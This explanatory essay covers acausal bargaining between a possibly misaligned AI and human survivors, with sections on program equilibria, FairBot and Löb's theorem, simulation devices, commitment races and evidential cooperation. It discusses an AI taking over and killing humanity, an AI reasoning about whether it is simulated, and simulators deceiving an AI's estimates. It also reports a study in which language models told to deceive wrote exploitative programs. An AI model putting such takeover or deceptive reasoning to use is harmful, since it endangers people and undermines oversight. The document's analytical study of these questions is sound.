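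Some commenters thought a firm commitment would be dangerous because someone might exploit it. After the discussion, Matolcsi weakened his promise. He said that if he lives to see a successful future, he will remember how frightening the present was, and will argue for the scheme and help pay for it unless someone has found a serious new objection.

Survivors might also be able to help using fewer resources, by simulating many possible worlds, finding people whom an AI is about to kill, and bringing them out of the simulation to live in the successful world. One commenter asked what rewarding the AIs would add. It would matter to anyone who cares whether the original people go on living on the original Earth. Matolcsi cares about this, though he admits that the preference may not be fully coherent, since he also believes that many copies of the same people exist.

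### Offers and threats

In his 2022 essay, Soares argues that a rational AI would ignore any plan to make simulated copies of it suffer unless it gives in. He calls this a threat because people would spend their own resources to make things worse for the AI, only to change its behaviour. The AI would refuse for the same reason FDT gives for refusing a blackmailer.

One way to tell an offer from a threat is to ask whether the AI would prefer that the other side had never thought of influencing it. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to prefer that in the case of Matolcsi's proposal. Refusing leaves it no worse off than if the proposal had never been made, and accepting on the right terms means more paperclips across all the worlds it cares about. It might adopt a policy of ignoring blackmail, but it has no reason to do the same with this proposal.

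The case is harder if the AI cares about its own experiences. Soares maintains in the comments that the proposal is then a threat, but whether he is right depends on how the AI values its copies. Suppose it would certainly survive in base reality, and simulators create nine more copies of it, each with a 25% chance of survival if it refuses to cooperate. The expected number of surviving copies rises from 1 to 3.25, so an AI that cares about the total is better off even if it refuses, and the proposal is an offer. But the average chance of survival falls from 100% to 32.5%. For an AI that cares about the average, the proposal is a threat, because it would prefer not to have been simulated and full cooperation would at best restore that chance to 100%.

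Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to be better off for having been created, even if it refuses to cooperate, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the AI won't treat the proposal as a threat. Under this rule, if an AI were permanently miserable and knew that kind simulators would never create such a being, it could conclude that it was in base reality and kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this risk because he thinks it would be wrong to create miserable AIs just to keep a real one unsure whether it is simulated.

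Matolcsi is less careful about deception. He suggests that simulators could make a simulated AI underestimate humanity's chance of success, so that an AI in base reality couldn't trust its own estimate. He isn't sure this would be ethical. Simulators could also simulate unusually incompetent civilisations, which would lead the AI to suspect that more competent ones exist outside the simulation. One commenter warned that mature superintelligences might retaliate against anyone who tricked younger ones. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't trying to make any AI act against its own interests. That fairly describes the ten-planet offer, but it fits badly with interfering in the AI's reasoning, since an AI that can't trust its own estimates can't tell whether the deal is good for it.

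Soares also assumes that the AI would have thought carefully about threats. Matolcsi thinks commenters were too confident of this, and that the first AI to take over might follow something closer to CDT. Such an AI might give in to a threat, but it would give in to other people's threats too. Soares adds that if a plan works only on an AI with one particular flaw, the AI's makers have to give it exactly that flaw, which may be as hard as aligning it. An offer that benefits the AI avoids this problem because it can appeal both to an AI that gives in to threats and to one that ignores them.

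## How two agents can model each other without endless regress

In a bargain without contact, each side's behaviour depends on a prediction of the other's. Suppose A decides what to do by simulating B, and B decides by simulating A. To simulate B, A has to reproduce B's simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on. Neither computation finishes, so neither agent acts.

A faster computer wouldn't end the regress, and perfect prediction by some other method can lead to a contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the contradiction with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If the first is going to play heads, the second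 foresees this and plays tails. But the first foresees that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it would play heads. Assuming that it would play tails leads to the same problem.

The deal in which survivors reward an AI for sparing humanity can avoid the regress, because only the survivors run simulations. They adopt a fixed rule and see how the AI behaves, while the AI only has to predict that they will follow the rule. The regress returns if the survivors base their offer on what the AI would accept, and the AI decides what to accept based on the offer it expects. Most known solutions come from games in which the players can read each other's source code.

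### Programs that look for a copy

In a program game, each player submits a program to play on their behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own program.

One program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and otherwise defects. It only compares two texts, so there is no regress. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5. If both players submit the copy-checking program, each gets 3. If one of them submits anything else, the other's copy-checking program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

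Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, for any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, there is a program equilibrium that produces them. The one condition is that each player gets at least as much as they could if the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1.

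Checking for a copy is fragile because any difference in the programs' text leads to defection. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one program or writing one in C++ and the other in Python would be enough. Two parties who have never communicated are very unlikely to write the same text.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

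FairBot responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, checking every proof up to some maximum length. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Against a program that always cooperates, it finds a short proof and cooperates. It defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists.

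Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as long as the maximum proof length is large enough. This is less obvious because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so you might expect both searches to fail and both bots to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted mutual defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

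They do so because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for a particular statement P can also prove P itself. This is surprising because a statement like "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" sounds harmless. But a system that could prove it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

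Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. The match goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P short enough for FairBot to find.
2. Both FairBots would find it. It would show each of them that its opponent cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true.
3. This reasoning depends only on FairBot's code, so the proof system can reproduce it. The system therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
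4. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P.
5. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

Neither program has to take the other on trust. To see why step 4 holds, let S be the self-referential sentence "If S is provable, then P is true." Suppose S is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof of P, and by step 3, P is true. So if S is provable, P is true. This conclusion is S itself, so the argument proves S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

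The original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version for programs with a limit. If the limit is k characters, the proof that FairBot needs has to mention k, but writing k takes far fewer than k characters. In a suitably efficient proof system, the length of the proof grows roughly in line with the number of digits in k, so the proof fits within the limit if k is large enough.

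The two programs don't need the same code or the same limit on proof search. Critch shows that they cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and each has a high enough search limit given the length of the other's code. A program that always cooperates also meets these conditions, so they don't by themselves prevent exploitation. FairBot avoids exploitation because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other program will, and no such proof exists for a program that defects.

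Critch sees this as a challenge to causal decision theory (CDT). If two FairBots in separate rooms print their moves at the same moment, neither move affects the other, so CDT seems to favour printing "defect". But a program that printed "defect" wouldn't be FairBot, and its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replies that cooperation between programs doesn't require an acausal theory. A CDT agent choosing which program to submit has a causal reason to submit a cooperative one, because the other program will read it.

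The two claims are compatible because they concern different choices. DiGiovanni's agent chooses a program before anyone reads it, as a creator does, whereas Critch's FairBot is already running, like the agent a creator has built. A creator who follows CDT could therefore build an agent that keeps bargains it would break if it followed CDT itself.

FairBot doesn't always get as much as it could, because it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone when it could defect and get 5. This is like cooperating with Soares's rock, which an agent following a logical decision theory would exploit. A more serious limitation for AI is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

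### Cooperating at random to end the regress

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that requires no proofs. With a small probability, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates what its opponent would do against it and copies that move. Suppose A and B both use this program and the probability is 10%. A match might go as follows:

1. A draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.62. This is above 0.1, so A simulates B.
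2. The simulated B draws 0.35, so it simulates A.
3. This simulated A draws 0.04, which is below 0.1, so it cooperates immediately.
4. The simulated B copies that move and cooperates.
5. The real A copies the simulated B and cooperates.

The real B runs its own chain of simulations, which may be longer or shorter. Both players must cooperate, because the last program in each chain cooperates and all the others copy it. If each program has a 10% chance of cooperating without running a simulation, a player runs nine simulations on average, and the chance of needing more than 50 is about 0.5%. A program that always defects would get 5 in 10% of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.4, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

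Oesterheld's program only has to run its opponent, so it works even if the opponent is a neural network that nobody understands. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that it also cooperates with FairBot. Löb's theorem helps explain why. If there were a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot, FairBot would find it and cooperate. Oesterheld's program would then cooperate whether or not it simulated FairBot. Two designers can therefore cooperate even if they choose different methods.

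The program doesn't extend easily to three players. If each player simulates both of the others, with a 10% chance of stopping instead, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and their number may grow without limit. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, isn't a general solution. If the simulated player defects, it may be punishing the third player for defecting, and you can't tell which of them to punish.

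Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The programs use it to work out how many levels of simulation remain, and each level starts further along the sequence, so the process always ends. They can then reach any outcome that gives every player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. This makes trade without contact difficult for a group of civilisations, because they would have to settle on the same sequence without discussing it.

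### Language models that submit programs

Until recently, people wrote all the programs in this research. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand such programs and write their own.

They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance, as Oesterheld's program does.

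The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 play by submitting Python programs that could read each other. After each match, each copy saw its opponent's program and the results, and could rewrite its own program. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive the opponent when it would help. The copies told to deceive wrote programs that used feints and tried to exploit their opponents, but they did not substantially outscore them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also report that changing populations of such models settle into approximate program equilibria.

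This suggests that language models can play program games, but it is weaker evidence that they can cooperate in a single encounter. Each match lasted ten rounds and the models played ten matches, so they also had the usual reasons to reciprocate in a repeated game. Predicting how a strategy responds to constant cooperation is much easier than predicting an opponent that is trying to predict you. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

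*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code. A model would read an opponent's program and predict its behaviour without having to prove anything about it. This avoids some of the practical difficulties of program equilibrium, but unlike a valid proof, the prediction can be wrong.

### Reflective oracles

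Fallenstein and colleagues take a more abstract approach, based on reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even for programs that consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p, no if it is below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

This freedom removes the contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and both answers are allowed. Similarly, two players with access to the oracle can play Matching Pennies by each choosing heads with probability one half.

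Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who use the oracle to choose the act with the best causal effects always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. They also prove that for each Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

The only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, so two CDT agents with a reflective oracle would predict each other perfectly and both defect. FairBot cooperates because its code makes its move depend on its opponent's, and mutual prediction alone doesn't create that dependence. In a game with several equilibria, the players also have to consult the same oracle, because its answers determine which equilibrium they play. Parties who can't communicate would need some other way to settle on an equilibrium.

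### When one player can simulate the other

If only one player can simulate the other, there is no regress. Kovařík and colleagues used this case in their 2023 paper to study when simulation helps. In their example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from the company Bobble invest it. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble make $25,000 each. If Bobble has told the AI to steal, Bobble gets both the investment and the profit, $150,000 in total. In equilibrium, Alice expects Bobble would probably steal, so she doesn't hire it and neither of them gains anything.

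Bobble then gives Alice enough of the AI's source code that she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it and find out what it will do. There is now an equilibrium in which Bobble is honest 93% of the time, and Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it.

Neither side gains by changing its strategy, because each side's options pay the same on average. Alice makes an average of $16,250 whether she trusts Bobble blindly (0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000) or simulates it (0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000). Bobble makes $25,000 by being honest and the same on average by stealing, which earns it $150,000 one time in six. Both are better off than in the old equilibrium, where Alice stays away, although that equilibrium still exists.

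If simulation costs only $1,000, Bobble steals 1% of the time. Alice simulates just as often as before, because her rate depends on how tempting theft is for Bobble, not on what the simulation costs her. More generally, Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players in games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated, provided a mild technical condition holds.

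In other games, it can be a disadvantage to know what the other player will do. In this example, your payoff comes first:

| | Other plays Left | Other plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| You play Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| You play Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better with Left whatever you do, so you play Down and get 2, while they get 1. But if they know that you will simulate them and choose your best reply, they play Right. Your best reply is then Up, so you get 1 and they get 2. Being able to simulate the other player can therefore leave you worse off, even if simulation is free and optional.

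Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose you invite someone to join a business that would earn each of you 100, and they will keep their share in an account with a password. If you can easily simulate how they choose the password, you will steal the money. They expect this and refuse to join, so neither of you earns the 100. An AI that must let its makers simulate it before they will trust it could have this problem, because the simulation might reveal much more than whether it keeps its promises.

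### Simulating both players together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that simulates both agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the simulation to the real agents before they choose. You might expect the agents to cooperate in case they are in the simulation.

This fails if the device runs only one simulation. The real agents have seen a simulation and the simulated agents haven't, so the real agents know they are real. Nothing they do now can influence anyone's prediction of them, so they both defect, whatever the simulated agents did.

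Cooperation becomes possible if the device is recursive, meaning that the simulated agents also have one, as do the agents they simulate, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, the device has a small chance, perhaps 1%, of not running another simulation. Each agent sees the results of all the simulations nested below it before choosing, but it can't tell whether an agent above it is watching its own choice in the same way.

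Suppose every agent follows grim trigger, a rule under which an agent cooperates if everyone in the nested simulations cooperated and defects otherwise. You are one of these agents, have seen only cooperation, and care only about the payoff in the real game. If the chance of refusal at each level is 1%, you have a 1% chance of being real and a 99% chance of being simulated. If you cooperate, the real game ends in mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 3. If you defect and are real, the payoff is 5. If you defect and are simulated, the real agents see your defection and both defect, so the payoff is 1. The average payoff from defecting is therefore 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04. With these payoffs, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the chance of refusal is no more than 50%.

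Kovarik and colleagues prove that such a game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly with the same partner. The deepest simulation finishes first and corresponds to the first round, while the real game corresponds to the last. Only the last round counts, but the players don't know which round is last, so their choices in every round matter. The equivalence holds for any number of players and under most ways of assigning probabilities to the level a player might be at.

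Unlike Dr. Evil, the agents in this game care about what happens to them inside a simulation only for its effect on the real game. The device could therefore work for an AI that wants more paperclips in the real world.

A known limit on the number of simulations brings back the original problem. An agent that has seen the maximum number knows that it is real, so it defects. An agent that has seen one fewer knows that anyone above it will defect regardless, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies at every lower number. Computers can't run infinitely many simulations, so cooperation requires the agents to be uncertain about the limit.

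### Too many possible bargains

Folk theorems apply to recursive simulation as they do to repeated games, so it allows unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. Kovarik and colleagues give an example of extortion. One agent threatens to defect forever unless the other lets it defect whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10. At the usual payoffs, the extorter would get about 3.2 on average and the victim about 2.7. The victim still does better by submitting than it would under mutual defection, where it would get only 1. With more extreme demands, the victim could end up with barely more than 1.

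Suppose that an AI must give up one planet to spare the Earth and that survivors elsewhere would give it up to 1,000 planets for doing so. Leaving aside the chance that either side doesn't exist, any transfer of between one and 1,000 planets is better for both than no deal. If the AI has committed to accepting no less than 500 planets and the survivors have committed to giving no more than ten, the humans on Earth die even though hundreds of possible deals would have saved them. The two sides can't talk, so they can't discover the mismatch and correct it.

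DiGiovanni calls this a bargaining problem rather than a collective action problem, in which everyone agrees on which outcome to aim for and only needs a way to reach it. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is usually a collective action problem, and programs like FairBot can solve it. Bargaining is more like the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. FairBot can check that its opponent will cooperate, but someone still has to decide which outcome counts as cooperating.

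### Commitment races

A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins at Chicken if the other driver sees it in time. Similarly, an agent that commits to a high demand can gain if the other side adapts to it. But an agent that waits to learn the other side's commitment can only adapt. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, before it learns or even considers what the other will do. If both commit to high demands, they get the outcome both were trying to avoid.

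Suppose two agents have to divide ten planets and get nothing if their demands total more than ten. An agent that could be sure of getting five by asking for five would expect to do better by demanding eight if it thought the other would give in more than 62.5% of the time. Two agents might each think this about the other without being stupid, because they might be confident in different things. DiGiovanni doesn't expect high demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. But he doubts that every powerful AI will find the risk too great.

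A common reply is that an agent should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones often enough to make them unprofitable. If someone demands eight of the ten planets, you could agree 62% of the time and otherwise refuse. They would get 4.96 on average, slightly less than the five they could have had. This works well against someone who predicts your policy and adapts to it. DiGiovanni points out that they may not adapt, for the same reason that you don't adapt to them. They may have committed to eight because they expected most agents to give in, and you would then fail to reach a deal 38% of the time.

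The policy would also work if almost every agent capable of such bargaining adopted it. But different agents will have faced different opponents, so they may have learned different ways to bargain. Even two agents with the same decision theory can describe the problem differently or start with different beliefs about who they are likely to meet. Neither can assume that choosing a fair demand makes the other choose one too. A shared norm might help if each had reason to expect the other to follow it, but they would still have to agree on what it requires.

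Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a procedure for agents who disagree about what is fair. You start with the outcome you consider fair, perhaps worth 100 to each side. If the other side doesn't accept it, you offer outcomes that are worse for you and slightly worse for them, such as 98 for you and 99 for them, then 96 and 98. They do the same from their own starting point. You eventually reach an agreement that is worse than an ideal one but better than a fight, and neither of you gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

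DiGiovanni objects that an agent may not want to take part. He imagines a hostile AI, Clippy, that expects a friendly AI to back down if the alternative is a costly fight. With the procedure, the friendly AI would have less to fear and might demand more, so Clippy declines to take part. The friendly AI could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would have to verify what it would have demanded without the procedure. That is harder to verify than most promises, especially for parties that can't communicate.

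Updateless reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. The reasoning that supports paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also gives an agent a motive to ignore what it learns about the other agent's demand, since reacting to it would weaken its own position. If both agents ignore this information, they are back in a game of Chicken, each relying on its initial guess about the other.

One commenter, interstice, suggested leaving these problems to future AIs, which should be better at solving them and will know more about their situation. DiGiovanni replied that an early AI might make a commitment before it had thought the problem through, or its makers might build one in. Skill at other problems wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Overall, he still thinks intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he argues that the usual reasons for expecting this are too weak to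 justify much confidence.

In a later review of his essay, DiGiovanni called "equilibrium" a misleading frame for game theory, and for acausal trade in particular. He didn't develop the point there, but there is at least one good reason to agree. In an equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's. People who deal with each other repeatedly can approach one by trial and error, and people who can talk can agree on one. Parties that never interact can do neither, so a bargain's stability is little reason to think they would reach it.

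### What creators and simulators can't read

Program equilibrium requires each side to read the other's code, but an agent and its creators or simulators can't both do this. The agent can't read its simulators' code, and nothing its developers have written is source code for their own decisions. The developers have the AI's code and parameters, but they can't prove much about what it will do.

A side that has the other's code may still have the wrong code. Kovařík and colleagues note that the other party might supply fake code or change it after sharing it. Developers who test an AI and then keep training it face a version of this problem, as do survivors who simulate an AI that later rewrites itself.

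The recursive device also needs simulations that the agents can't tell from reality, which is easy in some cases. Kovarik and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob each let a third person, Cecile, donate up to $100,000 of their money to a charity. Each gives her a program that reads the amounts from the nested simulations and outputs a new amount. The programs receive only a list of numbers, which doesn't reveal whether their output will move real money. But if each program had to make the donation through its owner's online bank account, Cecile would need to build a convincing replica of the bank's systems. An AI taking over a planet interacts with far more of the world than that, so its situation would be harder to simulate convincingly.

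Kovarik and colleagues expect that people would use the device only if everyone involved thought they would gain, because each player has to hand over their choice to a program that others can simulate. This would give players some protection against extortion, which an AI simulated without its consent lacks. Such an AI also doesn't know what game it is in, because it has to guess what its simulators want and what they would offer in return.

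An AI can't check its simulators' intentions the way FairBot checks its opponent's code, so it can respond only to terms it could work out from general knowledge. It could work out a simple rule, such as rewarding any AI that leaves its humans alone, much more easily than a detailed contract. The size of the reward is still a problem. If the survivors simulate the AI first and give it whatever it demands, they are in the same position as the player who did worse by being able to simulate. If they fix the reward in advance, the AI has to guess how large it is.

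## How accurate the model has to be

Two parties that can't read each other's code have to rely on models that leave things out and may be wrong. How good a model has to be depends on its purpose. A creator deciding whether to release an agent needs to predict one choice, such as whether the agent will keep a promise, and can be wrong about everything else. A simulator who wants to influence an agent in base reality needs to build a world that the agent can't distinguish from its own. If the agent can see a difference, it will know that no simulator will reward it.

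Whether a simulation fools the person inside it and whether it predicts their behavior are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Pilots in a flight simulator know they are in one, but how they handle an engine failure there is a good guide to how they would handle a real one. Even a perfect replica of someone's surroundings won't let you predict what they will do if they decide by tossing a coin. So a bargain that relies on prediction can still work even if nobody could fool a superintelligence.

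### The accuracy that EDT requires

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the accuracy that a bargain needs depends only on the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, let a be the probability that the predictor is right about you, whichever choice you make. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000a. If you take both, the opaque box is full only if she was wrong, so the expected value is $1,000,000(1 − a) + $1,000. Taking one box is better when

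1,000,000a > 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000,

or a > 0.5005. A predictor who is barely better than a coin is good enough.

The Prisoner's Dilemma requires a more accurate model. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. Cooperating has an expected value of 3p, and defecting has an expected value of p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

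The accuracy threshold falls as the gains from the deal grow relative to what you could get by cheating. The table includes the earlier trade between an agent with plenty of time and one with plenty of space, where each can produce either 1 unit for itself or 10 for the other.

| Game | Accuracy required |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with $1,000 and $1,000,000 | 50.05% |
| Trade between time and space | 55% |
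| Prisoner's Dilemma | 71.4% |
| Newcomb's problem with $1,000 and $2,000 | 75% |

A single figure for accuracy is enough only if the other side is equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors. Suppose your partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with 40% of cooperators and never with a defector. Cooperating is then worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 1, so you should cooperate. Another partner cooperates with every cooperator, but also with 60% of defectors. If cooperators and defectors are equally common, this partner makes as many mistakes as the first. But cooperating is now worth 3 and defecting is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, so you should defect. At these payoffs, mistakenly cooperating with defectors weakens the incentive to cooperate more than mistakenly defecting against cooperators does.

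A predictor can also be right most of the time without knowing anything about you. If 90% of people take only the opaque box, a predictor who always fills it is right 90% of the time. But the box is then full whatever you do, so even EDT recommends taking both. EDT's recommendation depends on how much more likely the opaque box is to be full if you leave the $1,000 than if you take it. In the standard version, the difference has to be more than 0.1 percentage points for EDT to recommend leaving the $1,000.

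### Why other theories count accuracy differently

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) rejects these calculations. They use one probability that the other side cooperates if you cooperate and another if you don't, whereas a CDT agent uses the same probability in both cases. It agrees that its own cooperation would be good news about the other side, but sees no reason to give anything up for good news about something it can't affect.

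Soares thinks it makes no difference that real predictors are imperfect. He divides Newcomb's problem into the case where the predictor reasoned correctly and the case where she didn't. If she was wrong, everyone agrees that you should take both boxes. If she was right, taking one box gets you $1,000,000 and taking both gets you $1,000. Soares argues that the leading decision theories all combine such cases in the same way, and that anyone who disagrees with him about an imperfect predictor must therefore also disagree about a perfect one. He says he has only sketched the proof.

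A defender of CDT can refuse to divide the problem like this. Once the predictor has filled the box, your choice determines whether she was right, so you can't treat her accuracy on this occasion as a fixed fact to weigh before choosing.

You might also be unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an FAQ on cooperation between distant agents, describes an argument by MacAskill and colleagues that you should then give more weight to the theory under which more is at stake. If your credence is e in EDT and 1 − e in CDT, the average gain from taking one box is $1,000,000 × e(2a − 1) − $1,000. The required accuracy is 50.05% with full credence in EDT, and rises to just 50.5% with 10% credence. This assumes that a dollar under one theory can be compared with a dollar under the other, which a committed defender of CDT may deny.

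Functional decision theory (FDT) and its relatives require the prediction to depend on how you reason, however good the predictor's record is. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box for everyone except specialists in decision theory, who are especially likely to take both boxes. She may do better than chance, but she would have treated you the same way however you reasoned about the problem, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory usually agrees, because you already know your profession and your choice tells you nothing more about the box. The two theories disagree if the predictor sorts people by something they don't know about themselves.

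Similarly, developers who predict an AI's behavior only from how earlier models behaved could be right almost every time. Under FDT, the AI would still have no reason to reciprocate unless those models reasoned the way it does.

### Predicting a choice without predicting the whole agent

A predictor who does track your reasoning doesn't have to track all of it. Soares imagines one who can't foresee what you would draw on a whiteboard, but can easily foresee whether you will take one box. The drawing might depend on your mood, your memories and what you saw that morning. If you have settled views on decision theory, your choice of boxes depends on a short piece of reasoning that many other minds could also go through.

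Soares also describes two people who recognise that they are in the same simple game, do the same arithmetic and so make the same move. If they instead had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same one, they would probably fail to match, because the reasoning they share isn't enough to determine what to draw.

How much a predictor needs to know depends on the agent. Soares accepts that when someone is still wavering over Newcomb's problem, their choice depends on much more of their personality than if they had already decided, including how they react to the last argument they heard. An AI that always keeps its promises is easier to predict than one that reconsiders each time.

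Matolcsi's AI has to decide whether to spare humanity, which is more complicated than choosing a box. It must estimate how often humanity succeeds and how bad a delay would be, and a small difference in either estimate could reverse its decision. I think the accuracy needed here is somewhere between what the boxes and the drawing require.

A predictor that can't tell one AI from another may still be accurate enough for acausal bargaining, depending on what the AIs value. Suppose 1,000 AIs each deal with a different partner. An AI that cooperates gives up one paperclip, and an AI whose partner cooperates gains three. The partners can't tell the AIs apart, so each cooperates with a probability equal to the share of AIs that cooperate. If one more AI cooperates, every partner becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate. That AI's own expected gain is only 0.003 paperclips, but the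 expected gain across all 1,000 AIs is three. An AI that values paperclips wherever they are should therefore cooperate, while one that cares only about its own should not. This requires the partners to estimate accurately how many AIs cooperate, even though they can't observe them.

### Cooperation through correlation alone

If enough agents make similar decisions, they may have a reason to cooperate without modelling anyone in particular. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extends Hofstadter's superrationality to civilisations that can never interact. It starts with a game for twenty people. If you cooperate, each of the others gets $2, and if you defect, you get $5. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect.

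Under EDT, you should cooperate if doing so is evidence that more than 2.5 additional players will cooperate. With 19 other players, each has to be about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if you do than if you don't. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold of 5/7 means a difference of 43 points. With 1,000 other players in Oesterheld's game, a difference of a quarter of a point would be enough.

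The universe may contain far more agents than that, most of them too far away to affect us. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little left to reduce where you live. You can add 1 unit to what you value or 100 units to what distant agents value, such as art and science. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art may have plenty of it and be surrounded by suffering she could easily relieve. If she reasons as you do, your decision to help others is evidence that she will do the same. This is called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

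Evidential cooperation doesn't require you to know that a particular agent exists or to be able to help her. Oesterheld argues that you should help agents who can do nothing for you, because your decision may be correlated with those of agents who can help you but whom you can't help. Cooperation of this kind therefore needs only correlated decisions, not the mutual prediction that a bargain requires. You still need some idea of what distant agents tend to value. If you follow Critch's case for reasoning about whole populations of civilisations, you would ask what those civilisations typically value.

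The correlations can be very weak. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents are not correlated with you, and that your cooperation makes each of the rest 1% more likely to cooperate. If the rest number a billion, you can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. He denies that this is a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. If a box contains a million balls and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, you can be confident that quite a few are blue. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* points out that this reply would fail if the chances weren't independent, so that you would probably influence nobody but might influence everybody.

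### How quickly does correlation fall?

In a large universe, you also give up more by cooperating. If you use your resources to help others, that is evidence that distant agents who share your values will do the same, and so will use fewer resources for what you care about.

Suppose there are 100 sets of values, each held by the same number of agents. Each agent can either produce 1 unit for its own values or cooperate and produce 3 units divided equally among all 100. Let c measure the correlation between your choice and the choices of agents who share your values, and d the correlation between your choice and everyone else's. For each agent who shares your values, pursuing those values is evidence of c extra units for them, and cooperating is evidence of 0.03(c + 99d). Cooperating is better if d is more than about a third of c. The number of agents cancels out, so a bigger universe doesn't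 help if d is too small relative to c.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, expects the idea to fail here, arguing that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. If d were a tenth of c, cooperating in the example above would produce only a third as much of what you value as pursuing your own values would. He doubts that evidential cooperation should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences.

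Oesterheld is more optimistic. A near-copy of you who has forgotten a childhood memory, or who reads the instructions in a different font, will almost certainly make the same choice. Larger differences weaken the correlation, but he thinks it remains strong as long as they don't affect the reasoning. He also points out that agents with very different values can all follow EDT. Still, even if he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he wouldn't be nearly certain that the others would choose as he did.

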